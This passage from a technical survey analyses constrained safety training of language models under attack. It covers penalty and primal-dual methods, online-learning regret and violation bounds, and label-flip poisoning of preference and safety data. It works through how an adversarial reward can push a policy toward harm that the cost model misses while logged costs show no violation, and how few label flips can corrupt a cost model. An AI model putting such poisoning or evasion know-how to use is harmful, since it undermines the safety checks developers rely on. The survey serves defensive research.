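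However, $w$ must still be at least as large as the multiplier the Lagrangian method would need. With $w = 20$, the limit holds only until $R$ reaches 20.165. The method removes the delay but still needs a bound on the reward.

The theorem in the paper has the same requirement. It assumes that no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, and says that the best policy exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$ if

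$$w \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof compares a policy that exceeds the budget by more than $\varepsilon$ with the best policy within the budget. The first has a value below $R_{\max} - w\varepsilon$, which is at most zero. The second incurs no penalty, so if rewards are never negative, its value is at least zero and it is the better policy. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the same argument needs a weight of $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. Pandit and colleagues also add a KL penalty during training, which the theorem does not include.

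The paper lists a penalty weight of 20 and a clip of 50 on the scores. If rewards reached 50, the theorem would allow an excess of $50/20 = 2.5$. Costs in this method lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee would rule nothing out. To limit the excess to 0.05 with the same weight, a defender would have to keep rewards between 0 and 1. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't use $R_{\max}$ and that they chose a moderate weight by experiment.

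Their results concern a different threat, jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They replaced both Safe RLHF's cost model and its Lagrangian method, and tested the two changes separately on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test set. Human evaluators and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, judged the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, human judges | Safe and helpful, human judges | Safe, WildGuard |
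|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Changing only the objective raised the share of responses that human judges rated safe by 10.5 percentage points, and changing only the cost model raised it by 14 points. Making both changes raised it by 34.5 points, so most of the improvement over Safe RLHF depended on the new cost model. The penalty weight of 20 is also much larger than Safe RLHF's initial multipliers of 0.5 and 1, which may explain part of the gain from the objective.

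The new method's advantage was smaller when human judges compared pairs of responses to 1,172 of the researchers' own prompts. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate against Safe RLHF was 59.5% on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness. Against SACPO, it was 51.9% on harmlessness and 60.0% on helpfulness.

Pandit and colleagues also tried varying the weight between 3 and 10, which left many responses to jailbreaks unsafe. A fixed weight of 30 brought all responses within the safe range of their cost model, but many became much less helpful. This conflicts with the theory that a larger weight has no effect within the budget. This may be because the code applies the penalty to the average of each small batch. A batch can exceed the limit by chance even when the policy's true average doesn't, and the full penalty then applies.

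### When the updates do not settle

The multiplier may oscillate, although the calculations so far have assumed that it settles once it is large enough. If it is slightly too low, the policy becomes more harmful and the multiplier rises. By the time the policy has responded, the multiplier may be too high, so the policy becomes overcautious and the multiplier falls again. The policies can meet the budget on average over the cycle even if many of them exceed it. Pandit and colleagues point out that a guarantee about this average is of little use here, because developers can't obtain the average policy by averaging a large model's parameters.

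Methods that alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier, as Safe RLHF does, are called primal-dual. In their NeurIPS 2025 paper on constrained learning, Zhang and colleagues write that these methods often fail to converge, a premise they take from earlier work. Huang and colleagues, who proposed the one-shot method described earlier, say that such methods require a lot of computation and are often unstable.

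The problem may not affect every version. Du and colleagues prove limits on how far their primal-dual method can exceed the budget. Li and colleagues say it is an open question whether the last iterate converges for constrained language models, and they propose a modified method, optimistic primal-dual, to make it converge. The last iterate is the policy at the end of training, which is usually the one a developer would release.

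Zhang and colleagues use a dual-based method. They train the policy to maximise $r - \lambda c$ with the KL penalty at a fixed multiplier, then adjust the multiplier according to the policy's cost. The policy has already responded to the current multiplier, so its cost shows whether the multiplier should rise or fall. They prove that this method can find the best constrained policy, apart from a gap caused by the limits of the neural network. They say that methods that calculate the multiplier only once, before training the policy, don't reach the optimum for an actual network. They tested their method on two public preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

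The drawback is that each multiplier requires a lot of training. A defender could try fewer multipliers by using bisection, which works because the average cost of the best policy never rises as the multiplier grows. The defender would train a policy with the multiplier in the middle of the possible range, then search the upper half if the policy exceeded the budget and the lower half if it didn't. In the example, a reward limit of 10 gives a range from 0 to about 200, and finding the multiplier to within 0.01 takes 15 training runs. With a reward limit of 1, it takes 11.

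Zhang and colleagues assume bounded rewards and some slack, so the defender still has to control the scale of the reward. The reward function must also stay the same throughout the search. If a customer can change the scores between runs, the defender can no longer use the cost of a policy trained on the old reward to choose the multiplier for the new reward. To prevent this, a training service could require customers to submit the reward function before training begins, and the service could then run it on its own machines.

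## What is proved when rewards or costs change from round to round

Online learning theory applies when a training service can't fix the reward in advance. It studies a learner who makes decisions over many rounds while the rewards, the costs or both may change. If only the rewards change, some algorithms keep the average cost close to the budget and still get nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. If the costs can change arbitrarily too, no algorithm can guarantee both.

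### Regret and cumulative violation

In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks a policy $\pi_t$, uses it, and observes rewards and costs. Let $r_t(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy in round $t$, and let $g_t(\pi)$ be its expected cost minus the budget, so that a positive value means the policy is over the budget. Two totals measure the learner's performance:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(\pi^*) - \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(\pi_t), \qquad V_T = \sum_{t=1}^T g_t(\pi_t).$$

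The first total is the regret, the reward lost compared with $\pi^*$, the best single policy that someone who knew all the rounds in advance could have chosen. This policy must meet the budget on average over the run, but need not meet it in every round. The second is the cumulative violation.

The goal is to prove that the totals grow sublinearly, which means more slowly than $T$. If the total violation is at most $\sqrt{T}$, the average per round is at most $1/\sqrt{T}$, which approaches zero as $T$ grows. This bound guarantees an average of at most 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, whereas a bound of $T^{3/4}$ guarantees that only after 100 million.

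Cumulative violation lets safe rounds offset harmful ones. Suppose a harmful answer costs 1, any other answer costs 0, and the budget is 0.05. An attacker who supplies the prompts sends only innocent ones for 9,500 rounds, then only dangerous ones for 500 rounds, and the policy answers all of them in full. The cumulative violation is

$$500 \times 0.95 - 9{,}500 \times 0.05 = 0.$$

Positive violation, $\sum_t \max(g_t(\pi_t), 0)$, does not allow this offset and comes to 475 in the example. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) justifies this measure with the example of self-driving cars, where avoiding a collision today doesn't repair yesterday's crash. But $g_t$ is an average over prompts and responses, so very safe answers can still offset harmful ones within a round.

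Neither total guarantees anything about the policy at the end of training. If the positive violation over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, up to 2,000 of those rounds, including the last, could still exceed the budget by 0.05.

The table shows the main results without constants and logarithms. "Adversarial" means the values can change in any way within a fixed range, whether or not anyone intends harm. The slack $\rho$ is the largest amount by which any policy can stay below the budget, and $\xi$ is the slack of a safe policy that the learner already knows. $H$ is the number of steps in a round, and $C$ is the total amount of corruption.

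| Rewards | Costs | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Fixed distribution | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Adversarial | Fixed distribution, with a known safe policy | $\sqrt{T}/\rho + 1/(\xi\rho)$ | None in any round, with high probability |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | Grows with $T$, but the learner keeps a share of about $\rho/(\rho+H)$ of the best reward | $\sqrt{T}$, with offsets between rounds |
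| Corrupted by up to $C$ | Corrupted by up to $C$ | $\sqrt{T} + C$ | $\sqrt{T} + C$, without offsets |

### Adversarial rewards and stable costs

The first row is closest to an attacker who controls only the reward. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for a Lagrangian method. One part of the algorithm updates the policy to raise $r_t - \lambda_t g_t$, and another updates the multiplier $\lambda_t$ by the textbook rule.

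A simplified version of the argument, which ignores sampling error, shows why an adversarial reward does not break the method. Each part of the algorithm has a guarantee of its own. The policy updates do almost as well as any fixed policy $\pi$ on the combined score, and the multiplier updates do almost as well as a multiplier fixed at zero:

$$\sum_t \big[r_t(\pi) - \lambda_t g(\pi)\big] - \sum_t \big[r_t(\pi_t) - \lambda_t g(\pi_t)\big] \le A, \qquad -\sum_t \lambda_t\, g(\pi_t) \le B.$$

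Setting $\pi = \pi^*$ and combining the two gives

$$R_T \le A + B + \sum_t \lambda_t\, g(\pi^*).$$

Because the costs are stable, $\pi^*$ meets the budget in every round, so $g(\pi^*) \le 0$ and the last sum can't be positive. The regret is therefore at most $A + B$, which is of order $\sqrt{T}$ if the multiplier stays bounded. The rewards can change in any order because the guarantee for the policy updates allows for that.

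The violation bound comes from the multiplier. Each update adds the excess cost times the step size $\alpha$, so if the multiplier starts at zero and stays below its cap,

$$V_T \le \frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{\alpha}.$$

A multiplier that ends at 10 with a step size of 0.01 therefore allows a total violation of up to 1,000. This violation accumulates while the multiplier catches up with the reward. The theorem uses a step size of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, which gives a violation of order $\sqrt{T}$.

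Germano and colleagues assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so their adversary can change the rewards but not their scale. Their algorithm doesn't take the slack as an input. They prove that, with one constraint, the multiplier stays below $20H^2/\rho^2$ as long as the slack is at least $T^{-1/8}H\sqrt{20}$. With a slack of 0.05 and one step per round, the bound is 8,000, and the condition holds only after about $4 \times 10^{15}$ rounds. For any realistic run with so little slack, their weaker theorem applies, which gives regret and violation of order $T^{3/4}$.

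Their algorithm also needs full feedback: the reward and cost of every possible action after each round. Language model training scores only the responses that the policy generated, which is known as bandit feedback. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds of the same order for bandit feedback.

These results cover problems with finitely many states and actions. In 2026 researchers extended them to linear CMDPs, where a limited set of known features describes each state and action, so the number of states can be very large. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, were the first to prove sublinear regret and violation for linear CMDPs, both of order $T^{3/4}$. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial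 Rewards* (2026) covers a related class of problems and assumes the learner knows the constraint exactly. In October, *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) gave a method for linear CMDPs that achieves the best possible rate and remains practical to compute when there are many states.

### Staying within the budget in every round

A total violation of order $\sqrt{T}$ may be too much if anyone can use the policy during training. Some algorithms instead keep the expected cost within the budget in every round, with high probability. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) does this when the rewards are adversarial and the costs come from a fixed distribution. The learner must start with a known safe policy and an upper bound $b$ on that policy's expected cost.

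In each round, the algorithm calculates a cautious upper bound $u$ on the expected cost of the policy it would like to use. If $u$ is above the budget $d$, it uses the safe policy instead with probability

$$\frac{u-d}{u-b}.$$

Suppose the safe policy always refuses, so $b = 0$, and the budget is 0.05. If the new policy might give harmful answers up to 20% of the time, the algorithm refuses in 75% of rounds and uses the new policy in the other 25%. The expected cost is then at most $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. This rule doesn't use the reward, so an attacker can't loosen the limit by changing the reward.

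Staying safe throughout reduces reward, especially when the known policy has little slack. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first searches for a safer policy while staying within the budget, and finds one with at least half the largest possible slack within about $1/(\xi\rho)$ rounds. If the largest slack is 0.05, the search takes at most about 400 rounds when the known policy also has a slack of 0.05, and 20,000 when its slack is 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm that stays safe throughout can improve on this algorithm's regret bound by more than logarithmic factors.

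A learner without a known safe policy can't stay within the budget from the start. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) includes an algorithm for this case whose total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. According to Zuo and Stradi, that constant is of order $1/\rho^4$, where $\rho$ is the slack, and $1/\rho^4$ is 160,000 for a slack of 0.05. A language model developer has an advantage because a model that always refuses is easy to build and could serve as the known safe policy.

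### Why changing costs are harder

The regret argument above fails when the costs change from round to round. The policy $\pi^*$ then only has to meet the budget on average, so it may exceed it in some rounds. If the multiplier is high in those rounds, the last sum in the bound can be large.

This is not a flaw in one proof. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, showed that no algorithm can always match the best policy in hindsight while meeting the constraint. Their example is a game with a budget of zero. In each round, the learner chooses a bold or a cautious action while an opponent chooses whether the round is mild or strict. (The names are added here.)

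| | Mild round | Strict round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold action | Reward 1, cost $-1$ | Reward 1, cost $+1$ |
| Cautious action | Reward 0, cost $-1$ | Reward $-1$, cost $-1$ |

If half the rounds are strict, always choosing the bold action gives an average cost of zero and an average reward of 1. If all the rounds are strict, the learner can choose the bold action only half the time, and the average reward is zero. During a run of strict rounds, the learner can't determine which case applies.

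The opponent exploits this by keeping the rounds strict for as long as the learner has been bold more than three quarters of the time. If the learner never becomes more cautious, its average cost stays above 0.5 and it breaks the budget. Once the learner's share of bold actions falls to three quarters, the opponent makes the rounds mild until there have been as many mild rounds as strict ones, and then starts again.

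Suppose the switch comes after 100 strict rounds, in which the learner was bold 75 times and cautious 25 times, for a total reward of 50. Even if it is bold in all 100 mild rounds, it finishes with 150, while always being bold would have earned 200 and met the budget. Mannor and colleagues show that, over repeated cycles, the learner's average reward repeatedly falls at least 1/8 below the best policy's, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

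The result concerns guarantees against every possible opponent, so a learner may still do well when costs change. Mannor and colleagues note that the learner may also succeed in the same game with a different budget. They also find the highest average reward that a learner can guarantee with a single constraint. In this game, if half the rounds are strict, that reward is 0.5 instead of 1.

### Giving up reward to keep the limit

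Algorithms for adversarial costs must therefore weaken some guarantee, and most weaken the one on reward. Germano and colleagues call their algorithm "best-of-both-worlds" because it works for both stable and adversarial costs without being told which kind to expect. With stable costs, it has the guarantees described above. With adversarial costs, if the slack is large enough, the violation is still of order $\sqrt{T}$, but the learner is guaranteed only about $\rho/(\rho+H)$ of the best reward. In their 2025 paper, Stradi and colleagues prove the same with bandit feedback.

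A mixture of two policies explains the fraction. Suppose one policy stays at least $\rho$ below the budget in every round, while the best policy in hindsight may exceed the budget by up to $H$ in some rounds. Using the best policy with probability $w$ and the safe one otherwise keeps the expected cost within the budget in every round if

$$wH - (1-w)\rho \le 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w \le \frac{\rho}{\rho+H}.$$

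With a slack of 0.05 and one step per round, $w$ is just under 5%. This makes the guarantee of usefulness very weak, but a defender who cares mainly about limiting harm might accept it because the violation bound still holds.

Another option is to compare the learner with a policy that must meet the budget in every round. Against this benchmark, Stradi and colleagues again get regret and violation of order $\sqrt{T}$, given enough slack. The regret is small partly because the standard is lower. In the game, such a policy can be bold only half the time, so its average reward is 0.25 when half the rounds are strict. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) had earlier used a restricted benchmark to avoid the impossibility result in a more general setting.

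### When only some rounds change

Costs may be stable most of the time and change only occasionally. In their 2024 paper, Stradi and colleagues measure this with a corruption total. For the costs, it is

$$C_G = \min_{g} \sum_{t=1}^T \|\bar g_t - g\|_1,$$

where $\bar g_t$ lists the expected cost of every action in every state in round $t$, and $g$ is the fixed list that comes closest to all the rounds together. They define a similar total for the rewards and let $C$ be the larger of the two. If the cost of one action changes by 1 in 100 of 10,000 rounds and nothing else changes, then $C = 100$.

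They prove that regret and positive violation are both of order $\sqrt{T} + C$. In this example, the two terms are equal, so the corruption only doubles the bound. If the changes affected a constant share of the rounds, $C$ would grow in proportion to $T$ and the bound would guarantee nothing, which is consistent with the impossibility result.

A learner who doesn't know $C$ can run several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess of $C$, and gradually favour the ones that do well. Too high a guess weakens the violation bound, while too low a guess weakens only the regret bound. This is because the algorithm is optimistic and treats a policy as safe if its cost might be within the budget. A higher guess makes it more uncertain about the costs, so it tries more policies that turn out to be unsafe.

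In the 2024 result, $C$ includes changes in the reward, so an attacker who changes the reward in every round can make the bound useless even if the costs never change. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound in which $C$ counts only changes in the costs. The paper studies multi-armed bandits, in which the learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of actions and there are no states.

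With full feedback on the costs, their regret and positive violation are of order $\sqrt{T} + C$. With bandit feedback, the violation is of the same order, but the regret rises to $\sqrt{T} + C\sqrt{T}$. If $T = 10{,}000$ and $C = 100$, this regret bound is larger than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. The violation bound is only about 200 before constants and logarithms. They suspect that some extra regret is unavoidable but have not proved it.

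### Changing costs are not falsified costs

All these theorems measure violation using the true costs of each round, which the learner observes accurately apart from random noise. "Adversarial costs" therefore means that the real harm of an action can change from round to round, not that someone can report a harmful action as harmless.

Real costs can change from round to round during language model training. If a customer supplies new prompts in each round, the average cost of every policy changes with them, even if the cost model scores every response correctly. The results for adversarial costs are relevant to this case.

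The theorems do not protect against an attacker who falsifies the safety labels used to train the cost model. If the cost model makes the same errors throughout the run, the measured costs never change. Their corruption, as the theorems define it, is then zero, and the bounds are at their strongest however harmful the policy becomes.

The defender can connect the two quantities only by limiting the error in the cost. If $c_t$ is the true expected cost and $\tilde c_t$ the measured one,

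$$\text{true violation} = \text{measured violation} + \sum_{t=1}^T \big(c_t(\pi_t) - \tilde c_t(\pi_t)\big).$$

If the cost model understates the cost by 0.02 per round on average, the error adds $0.02T$ to the true violation over $T$ rounds. Longer training doesn't reduce this average error, whether it comes from an attacker or from honest mistakes.

### From small decision problems to language models

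Most of the bounds also become too large to be useful for a language model. In the 2024 corruption paper, the main term in the violation bound grows with the number of states times the square root of the number of actions. If each token is an action and each partial text is a state, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ states that are ten tokens long. Treating a whole response as one action removes the intermediate states but makes the number of actions enormous. The bounds for linear CMDPs don't depend on the number of states, but nobody has shown that a fixed set of known features describes the rewards and costs of text accurately enough.

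The algorithms also require the number of steps in a round and, in many cases, the total number of rounds as inputs. A cap on response length provides the number of steps. Relying on a total number of rounds is a problem if a customer can stop early, while the multiplier is still rising, because a bound that gives a small average over 10,000 rounds may allow a large average over the first 100.

The proofs also assume precise updates. Germano and colleagues' algorithm solves an optimisation problem over all possible policies in every round, and the 2025 version updates the policy separately in each state. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes it safer on one prompt can make it less safe on another. The regret argument needs a guarantee that the policy updates do almost as well as any fixed policy, but these papers don't prove one for PPO or GRPO on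 a neural network.

The mixing rule for staying within the budget in every round is easier to apply to language models. It requires a safe model, a reliable upper bound on the new model's average cost, and control over which of the two models answers each prompt. It works regardless of how the new model was trained, even if the reward was adversarial. But the guarantee no longer holds if a customer can download the new model's weights and run it without the safe model.

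## Protecting the cost model and its labels

All the guarantees so far apply to the cost the defender measures. In language model training, this cost usually comes from a cost model, which makes mistakes even when everyone is honest. An attacker who controls only the reward can steer the policy towards harm that the cost model misses, and an attacker who can also alter the safety labels can make the cost model miss more harm.

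### Rewarding harm that the cost model misses

Let $c$ be the true cost of a response, $\hat c$ the cost model's estimate, and $e = c - \hat c$ the error. Averaging over the policy's responses gives

$$J_C(\pi) = J_{\hat C}(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[e].$$

Constrained training keeps $J_{\hat C}(\pi)$ within the budget but does not limit the cost model's average error. That error depends on the policy, so a cost model that is very accurate on the reference model's responses can be very inaccurate on those of a policy trained with an adversarial reward.

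Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's responses are harmful, but the cost model gives them a cost of zero. All other responses are harmless and also get a cost of zero. The attacker gives the missed harmful responses a reward of $R$ and everything else a reward of 0. If $q = 0.001$ is the original share of missed harm, the best KL-penalised policy raises it to

$$p = \frac{q\,e^{R/\beta}}{1 - q + q\,e^{R/\beta}}.$$

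Missed harm makes up 12.9% of responses when $R/\beta = 5$ and 95.7% when $R/\beta = 10$. The measured cost stays at zero throughout, so the multiplier never rises and the training records show no violation.

Clipping the reward helps only if the limit is small compared with $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward limit of 1 still allows $R/\beta = 10$. To keep missed harm below 1%, the defender would have to hold $R/\beta$ below about 2.3. That limit would also prevent honest rewards from changing the relative odds of two responses by more than a factor of about 10.

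A better cost model gives limited protection because the attacker can cancel out each tenfold reduction in the reference model's share of missed harm by raising $R$ by $2.3\beta$. If that share were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, a reward of $R/\beta = 10$ would still raise it to 69%.

The attacker doesn't need to know where the cost model fails. If the reward is higher for harmful responses in general, the multiplier suppresses those the cost model detects, so training shifts towards those it misses.

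A cost model's mistakes can also follow patterns. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model was sensitive to keywords and gave some responses high costs regardless of how they used those words. Relying on keywords makes a model overcautious, and might also make the cost model miss harm expressed in neutral language. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that, even without an attacker, a sufficiently capable agent is guaranteed to generalise in an undesirable way if the errors in an evaluator's feedback follow a learnable pattern.

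A defender might respond by having people label some of the policy's responses and using their labels to update the multiplier. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows with a small example why this can fail. A safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, an unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost model predicts a cost of 0 for both. The true cost exceeds the budget of 0, so the multiplier keeps rising. But it multiplies the predicted cost, which is the same for both actions, so the policy keeps choosing the unsafe one.

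Safe RLHF updates its multiplier $\lambda$ from the cost model's output, which is zero here. If people's labels updated it instead, a rising multiplier would pull the policy back towards the reference model, because the formula divides the reward by $1 + \lambda$ and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. In the example with $R/\beta = 10$, a multiplier of 9 would cut the effective ratio to 1 and missed harm to about 0.3%. It would also shrink every honest reward to a tenth of its size, so the policy would learn much less.

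A safety margin can work if the average error on the policy's own responses is known to be at most $\varepsilon$, because keeping the measured cost below $d - \varepsilon$ then keeps the true cost below $d$. In the two-action example, the error on the chosen action is 1, so a margin can't help. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers models that predict the results of actions, likewise concludes that meeting an internal cost limit doesn't prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly.

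### Why a small KL distance is not enough

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, which suggests a way to limit the error. If the error always lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e] + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

The probability of any set of responses can differ between the trained model and the reference model by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the KL distance between them. This holds for every reward, but the bound is too weak to be useful. To guarantee that missed harm rises by at most 10 percentage points, the defender must keep the KL distance below $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$, which leaves room for very little training. Generating two responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the higher reward can already produce a KL distance of about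 0.19.

The table compares the bound with what happens in the example.

| $R/\beta$ | Missed harm | KL distance | Pinsker's limit on missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.008 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.51 | 50.6% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 6.43 | None |

A tighter bound is available if the defender knows the reference model's share of missed harm, $q$. The policy's share $p$ must satisfy

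$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

For $q = 0.1\%$, a KL distance of 0.02 limits missed harm to about 1.2%, and a distance of 0.37 limits it to about 10%. No bound based only on $q$ and the KL distance can be tighter, because the policies in the table reach this one exactly. The cost model can't measure $q$, since $q$ is the harm it misses, so people have to estimate it by checking responses that the cost model scores as safe.

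Both bounds also weaken when the KL distance is an average over prompts. If 1% of prompts are dangerous and the policy changes only on those, an average distance of 0.02 allows a distance of 2 on the dangerous prompts. At that distance, Pinsker's inequality only limits total variation to at most 1, which is true of any two distributions.

### When the attacker can alter safety labels

A cost model like Safe RLHF's learns from both harm rankings and safe/unsafe labels, and an attacker can do different damage through each.

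Only the safe/unsafe labels set the cost model's zero point, because the rankings are relative. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences, the preferred response is the safer of the two, but it can still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred responses in one version of the dataset to be unsafe. If an attacker alters enough of the safe/unsafe labels to lower every estimated cost by 1, the rankings stay correct, but the true average cost can exceed the budget by 1.

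If the attacker can alter enough labels, no algorithm can recover the truth from them. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, X and Y, and only one of them is harmful. An attacker who can reverse half the labels can produce the same dataset whichever response is harmful, with half the labels identifying X as harmful and half identifying Y.

The training algorithm's only input is the dataset, so it must produce the same policy in both worlds. If that policy gives X with probability $p$, the share of harmful responses is $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other. At least one of these is 50% or more, so no algorithm can guarantee meeting a 5% limit in both. A refusal known to be safe would solve this, but that knowledge is itself trusted information. The model would also have to refuse even though one of the two answers is safe.

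Disagreement among honest annotators makes the attack easier. If they identify the harmful response 70% of the time, an attacker needs to reverse only 20 labels in every 100 to leave an even split.

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) proves that when a learner relies on feedback from many people, most of whom may be hostile in some contexts, no way of combining their feedback is enough. The learner needs external audits, and the paper shows that these are sufficient in its setting.

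The defender has a better chance if the attacker can alter only a few labels for each response. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study a learner who asks for the same comparison $m$ times while an attacker can change at most $C$ of the answers, so the attacker can move the average answer by at most $C/m$. Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy if $m$ is large enough, and for large $C$ the required $m$ grows in proportion to $C$. They note that no algorithm can defend against an attacker who can change any number of answers.

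In their test on an 11-by-11 grid, the defended learner chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same rate as an ordinary learner without an attack. Their method raises the estimated reward to account for uncertainty, which encourages the learner to try options that the attacker may have made look bad. A cost model would need a cautious correction instead, because the attacker may have made harmful responses look safe.

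### How many flips an attack needs

Most research on label flips concerns a single preference signal, which trains either a reward model or, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy itself. The results may still be relevant to a separate cost model, since Du and colleagues describe fitting the cost with the same Bradley-Terry formula as the reward, using a separate dataset of safety comparisons. But the label-flip research doesn't cover the safe/unsafe labels that set the cost's zero point.

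Random label flips have to be common to do much damage. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers randomly swapped labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses for a reward model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion, it took about 33%. If a cost model's costs shrank by half in the same way, the multiplier would have to double to have the same effect.

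Deliberate flips can be far more efficient. According to *SAFER* (2025), earlier work manipulated reward models by flipping only 0.3% of the labels. Such a small share might be enough for a cost model too. If one kind of harm accounts for 0.5% of the safe/unsafe labels and the attacker reverses 60% of those, 0.3% of all labels change. A cost model that fitted the altered labels perfectly would give these harmful responses a cost of $\ln(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.4$, which is on the safe side of zero.

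*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives conditions under which no attack with $K$ flips can succeed. It studies DPO with log-linear policies, where a fixed list of features describes each response and training learns one weight per feature. Training stops when the gradient of the loss is zero. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient, calculated on the honest labels, at the weights that the attacker wants. Flipping a label adds a fixed vector to the gradient, so the attacker needs a set of flips that cancels $g^\dagger$ to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. One flip adds a vector of length at most $2\beta$, so the number of flips must be at least

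$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon}{2\beta}.$$

The attacker usually needs more than this, because the vectors point in different directions. Let $B$ be the length of the longest one, and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two. No attack with $K$ flips can succeed if

$$\big(\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon\big)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

The right side is the largest squared length that the sum of $K$ such vectors could have. Suppose $\|g^\dagger\|$ is ten times $B$ and the tolerance is zero. If two of the vectors can be parallel ($\mu = 1$), the condition rules out attacks with up to 9 flips. With $\mu = 0.1$ it rules out up to 27, and with $\mu = 0$ up to 99.

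The defender must repeat this calculation for each policy that the attacker might want. The calculation also requires the honest labels, so it can show how hard a trusted dataset would be to poison, but it can't rule out that someone has already altered a dataset. If the condition fails, an attack may or may not exist.

An attack needs fewer label flips when the reward model has few features relative to the amount of data. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* explains this for reward models with fixed features. The labels affect the trained model only through one weighted total per feature. With 70,000 comparisons and 4,000 features, the labels determine only 4,000 totals, so many different sets of flips have the same effect, and some sets are much smaller than others. The minimum number of flips never falls when the features are replaced with a richer set that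 can express everything the old set could.

In the same paper, the researchers tested this on language models trained with DPO, which also changes the features. They started with an attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make responses longer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 74,000 comparisons, they could reduce the number of flips by 8% to 13%, depending on the model. On HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000, they could reduce it by 20% to 30%, though the responses also lengthened less. They could not reduce it on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, where there were more features than training examples. These tests measured length, not harm, but they suggest that collecting more labels from an untrusted source doesn't necessarily make the model safer.

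### Training on data that may contain flips

Robust training methods are designed to limit the damage without knowing which labels are wrong. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker can change up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, including the features of the responses. Their simplest method trains the reward model on the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons that it can fit best. They prove limits on how much true reward the resulting policy loses.

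The limits depend on how well the data cover the possible responses. If the data cover every direction in the feature space, the limit on the loss grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$, through the factor $\varepsilon\exp(\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)})$. For 1% corruption, this factor is about 0.085. With a weaker assumption about coverage and $k$ features, the limit for a one-step problem grows as $k^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Rewards in this setting lie between $-\sqrt{k}$ and $\sqrt{k}$, so the loss cannot exceed $2\sqrt{k}$. Ignoring constants, the weaker limit at 1% corruption is above this maximum once there are more than 20 features, so it gives no useful guarantee for a language model, which has thousands.

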